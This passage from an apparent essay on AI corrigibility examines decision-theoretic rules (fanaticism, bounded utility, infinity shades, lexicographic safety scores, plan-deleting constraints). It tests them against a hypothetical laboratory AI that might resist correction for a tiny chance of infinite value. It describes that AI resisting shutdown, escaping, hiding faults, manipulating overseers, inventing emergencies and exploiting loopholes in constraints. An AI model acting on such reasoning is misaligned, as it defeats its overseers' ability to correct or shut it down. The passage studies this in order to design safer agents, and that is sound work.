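Tarsney proves that any rule offering such general protection leads to circular preferences, provided that every outcome could be at least a little better and that a sure better outcome always beats a sure worse one. Suppose the AI ignores differences in probability of one in a million. It holds a lottery ticket with a million equally likely results, each worth 1,001,000 small benefits. Someone offers to add one benefit to every result and take 1,000,001 benefits away from the first. The AI agrees, because the gain is certain and the loss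 has only a one-in-a-million chance. It then accepts the same offer for each of the other results in turn. After a million trades, every result has gained 1,000,000 benefits and lost 1,000,001, so the last ticket is certain to be worth one benefit less than the first. The AI therefore prefers the first ticket to the last, even though it preferred each new ticket to the one before.

A person has little reason to worry about a circle of a million trades, and a lower threshold makes the circle even longer. But an AI running as a thousand copies, each making a thousand choices a day, could complete a million-trade circle in one day.

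Tarsney recommends incomplete preferences rather than concluding that everyone should be a fanatic. An agent may have no preference between a sure benefit and a tiny shift in probability, as long as it treats its past choices as binding. It could accept 999,999 of the trades and refuse the last because that trade would leave it worse off than when it started. For overseers, incomplete preferences have the same drawback as imprecise credence, because an AI with no preference is free to resist.

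### Infinity shades

Bostrom considers a rule that needs no threshold, which he calls infinity shades. An agent following it ignores every possible world that contains infinite value, however probable, and maximizes expected value over the rest. The laboratory AI would then ignore all four hypotheses and accept correction to avoid the 1,000 units of harm. People formed their moral intuitions without thinking about infinite value, so the rule may match those intuitions well in ordinary cases.

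Using infinity shades can also go wrong in realistic cases. In Bostrom's example, a research council must choose between funding a group in Oxford, whose theory implies that the universe is infinite, and one in Cambridge, whose theory implies that it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good, and the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But an official who uses infinity shades ignores the worlds in which the Oxford theory is most likely to be true, and so funds Cambridge. An AI that manages a laboratory would face choices like this fairly often.

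The rule also makes the AI ignore dangers that its overseers would want it to consider. If the AI were 90 per cent sure that a new program would create endless suffering, it would give that prospect no weight. It would also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of creating a trillion happy lives to the same chance of creating endlessly many, because it counts the trillion and ignores the infinity. And because the rule still counts huge finite stakes, such as 10³⁰ units, a tiny remainder can still decide what the AI does.

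### The case for fanaticism

All these rules have odd consequences, and the defenders of fanaticism argue that any alternative will too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and have a ticket that guarantees one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and you accept each time. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. If every swap was an improvement, and improvements add up, you were right to trade a certain year for that ticket. You can avoid this conclusion by refusing some swap (timidity) or by denying that improvements add up (intransitivity).

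The argument also applies to infinite stakes and to remainders. An agent who would give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast finite good should also give it up for the same chance of an infinite one. Suppose resisting correction brings infinite good in every case where accepting it does, and in one more case in a trillion. The two acts are equally good in the cases where both bring infinite good. In the remaining cases, only resisting has any chance of infinite good, so it is better. Resisting is therefore better overall, however much finite good accepting would do.

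Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, which Jake summarizes, also builds a series of trades between probability and value. It assumes only that such trades are worth making and that transitivity holds. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism must either be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability or give up some common-sense principles. He also uses Derek Parfit's objection that what we ought to do now shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The same objection applies to an AI with capped utility, because its choices can depend on how well things are going in distant galaxies.

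Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* begins with a rescue case. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four people on a large one. Your boat can certainly reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose you don't know who is where, and every arrangement is equally likely. Going to the small island gives each of the five a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. Going to the large island gives each of them a 1/3 × 4/5 chance, or 4/15. The large island seems the better choice because it gives everyone a better chance. Learning who is on which island shouldn't change this, because it doesn't affect how many people each choice would save. With enough people on the large island, the same argument favors going there however small the chance of reaching it.

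This is the most persuasive of the arguments, because each person on the islands prefers a better chance of survival and nobody has to weigh a larger benefit against a smaller chance of getting it. An AI that caps total utility, or ignores small probabilities of saving anyone, has to rank some choices as worse even though they give everyone a better chance of survival.

But Kowalczyk admits that the argument's principles contradict one another once infinitely many people might exist. In one example, two ways of helping an infinite row of people have the same probabilities of saving the same numbers, which makes them equally good, yet one gives every person a better chance of being saved. Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no settled meaning in such cases, and that fanaticism could be true however we settle it. Because r+ involves infinitely many happy lives, the rescue argument supports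 a wager on a huge finite prize more firmly than one on an infinite prize.

Kowalczyk also suggests why fanatical conclusions seem wrong. Suppose an expert says that a small donation has one chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by one in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't be sure that donating is better than saving one life. The laboratory AI's D of 10⁻¹² must be far smaller than any realistic margin of error in r+, which is a reason to distrust its estimate of D. But a large enough stake can outweigh that distrust, as it did when the AI was barely better than a coin toss at judging D's sign.

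Fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilization at the limits of technology that is almost certain nobody can create infinite value. If its people were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on trying to create it anyway, instead of building a utopia. Fanatics must also value some gambles above every possible outcome of those gambles. The St Petersburg gamble, for instance, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite although every possible prize is finite.

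Each way of avoiding fanaticism gives up a different attractive principle:

| Rule | Principle it gives up |
|---|---|
| Bounded utility, tail discounting | A large enough increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability |
| Ignoring unlikely hypotheses one by one | An act that does at least as well in every case is at least as good |
| Quantile discounting | Preferences never run in a circle |
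| Incomplete preferences | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Infinity shades | An act that does at least as well in every case is at least as good |

For an AI facing correction, a cap or tail discounting seems to have the fewest drawbacks. Under either rule, ordinary harm determines the choice in the laboratory, and the result doesn't depend on how the AI divides its hypotheses. But both can fail if the AI is already confident of an endlessly good future, so overseers can't rely on either one alone.

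### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses five separate scores for its AI rather than deriving obedience from the value of its results. The scores measure whether the AI waits for approval, whether it leaves its off switch as usable as before, whether its messages are true, how far it avoids irreversible changes, and how well it does its task. The AI adds the scores together, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety, although the paper calls this a lexicographic ranking.

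Suppose the task score runs from −1,000 to 1,000 and has a weight of 1. Weights of 4,003 for waiting, 3,000 for the off switch, 2,002 for truthfulness and 2,001 for avoiding irreversible changes meet the paper's conditions, if irreversible acts get the full penalty. An AI that acts without approval lowers its waiting score from 1 to −1 and so loses 8,006 units. It could gain at most 8,005 from truthfulness, reversibility and the task together. It therefore waits even when it is certain that acting would bring the best possible task result, and a remainder of one in a trillion does not change its decision.

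This guarantee depends on the limit of 1,000, because the weights have to grow with the largest possible task score. If escaping could bring a task score of 10³⁰, an advantage of 10⁻¹² would be worth 10¹⁸ units, and the AI would give up its 8,006 units to get it. The paper doesn't consider infinite rewards, but no finite weight could outweigh them. Designers could instead use a strict ranking, in which the AI uses the task score only to break ties between safety scores. Even an infinite task score then couldn't outweigh a difference in safety scores.

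Even under a strict ranking, the paper's scores largely avoid the problem of an AI that imprisons technicians to protect its off switch, because the AI loses points for making the switch either more or less usable. The drawback is that it also loses points for repairing a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible AIs to do.

The paper extends its result to a finite number of steps, but only under demanding conditions. Each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and each safety margin must exceed 2M × γ/(1 − γ), where M is an upper limit on the AI's score in one step. The smallest margin is always less than a quarter of M, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth. To an AI this short-sighted, an endless stream of equal rewards is worth less than one eighth more than the first reward alone. The theorem therefore covers only AIs that would give little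 weight to endless happy lives.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would remove the competing task score. In a conversation with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms proposes training an AI with deference to human control as its sole objective and no moral values of its own. Other designs treat corrigibility as a constraint on a goal such as improving the world, and Harms argues that the goal gives the AI reasons to get around the constraint. Harms's essay *0. CAST* also recommends making corrigibility the only target, rather than one of several goals.

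Such an AI wouldn't value endless happy lives for their own sake, so r+ would give it no reason to escape. It resembles someone who rejects Pascal's wager because they don't want heaven infinitely much. Infinite stakes could return if training produced an AI that wanted to maximize obedience over the whole future. It might resist being shut down so that it could obey people forever. To prevent this, its goal would have to be about how it treats its overseers now, not how much obedience the future contains.

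Harms calls the plan extremely dangerous and would prefer a halt to the race towards superintelligence. At the time of the interview, nobody had published training runs or benchmarks that tested it. An AI without moral values would also have no objection of its own to overseers who wanted to do harm. The proposal gives a clear answer to the infinite wager, but there is no evidence yet that anyone can build an AI that fits it.

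### An AI that doubts its constraint

Suppose designers give the laboratory AI a firm rule against resisting correction. The AI is almost certain that the rule is right, but it gives a credence of one in a million to the view that it should maximize expected value without any cap. If it weighs that doubt like any other uncertainty, then with a D of 10⁻¹² and a stake of 10³⁰ units, resisting is worth 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹² × 10³⁰ = 10¹² units, which outweighs the loss of everyone on Earth. With an infinite stake, any nonzero doubt would be enough to favor resisting.

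Beckstead and Thomas show how general this problem is. They assume that an agent, and every theory it gives some credence to, ranks options by expected utility. They also assume that the agent prefers one option to another if at least one of those theories ranks the first higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If a single theory has unbounded utility, so does the sum, however small that theory's weight. The same argument is a problem for an AI with capped utility that isn't quite sure a cap is right.

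If designers assigned an infinite loss to breaking a rule, the AI would weigh that loss against the infinite gain, and a new remainder would still decide what it does.

One way out is for the AI to act on whichever theory it finds most credible, a view that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended. An AI that is almost certain of its rule would then follow it. But this makes the choice depend on how the AI divides its theories. If it gives 60 per cent of its credence to the rule and 40 per cent to maximizing expected value, it follows the rule. If it then splits the rule into three versions and gives each 20 per cent, maximizing expected value becomes the most credible theory, and the AI acts on that instead.

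A more promising reply is that the rule need not enter the calculation. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. Designers can build an AI that does so. The laboratory AI could first delete any plans that would prevent a correction, then calculate expected values for the rest. Similarly, a chess program never evaluates illegal moves, such as moving a rook diagonally, however much they would gain.

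The AI can still doubt the rule, tell its overseers so and argue for a different one. But its doubt can't affect its choice, because the step that deletes plans doesn't depend on its credences about ethics. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply, since this AI doesn't maximize expected utility over everything it could do. Overseers need the AI to accept correction more than they need it to satisfy every axiom of rational choice, even if a philosopher might call it irrational.

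Making the constraint work in practice is harder. An AI that is trained, rather than given a hand-written planning procedure, may end up with only a strong preference for accepting correction, which a large enough stake can outweigh. The AI also needs a way to tell which plans would prevent a correction. If it deletes every plan with any chance of doing so, it will have no plans left. If it allows plans with a chance below 0.001, it could carry out a thousand of them, each with an independent chance of 0.0009, and have about a 59 per cent chance of preventing a correction.

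Infinite stakes also give the AI a strong reason to look for loopholes. It might hide its fault before anyone thinks of correcting it, or persuade its overseers to change the rule, so the constraint has to cover deception and manipulation as well as escape. A cap on utility would help, because if the cap B is 10¹², a remainder of one in a trillion makes a loophole worth only one unit.

A constraint can have exceptions, unlike obedience that rests on an infinite stake. In the flood-barrier example, designers could let the AI finish closing the barrier before it shuts down. The AI may then have a reason to invent emergencies, so the designers would need to keep the exception narrow, perhaps ten minutes for that one task. That limit would stay the same however much credence the AI gives to baby universes.
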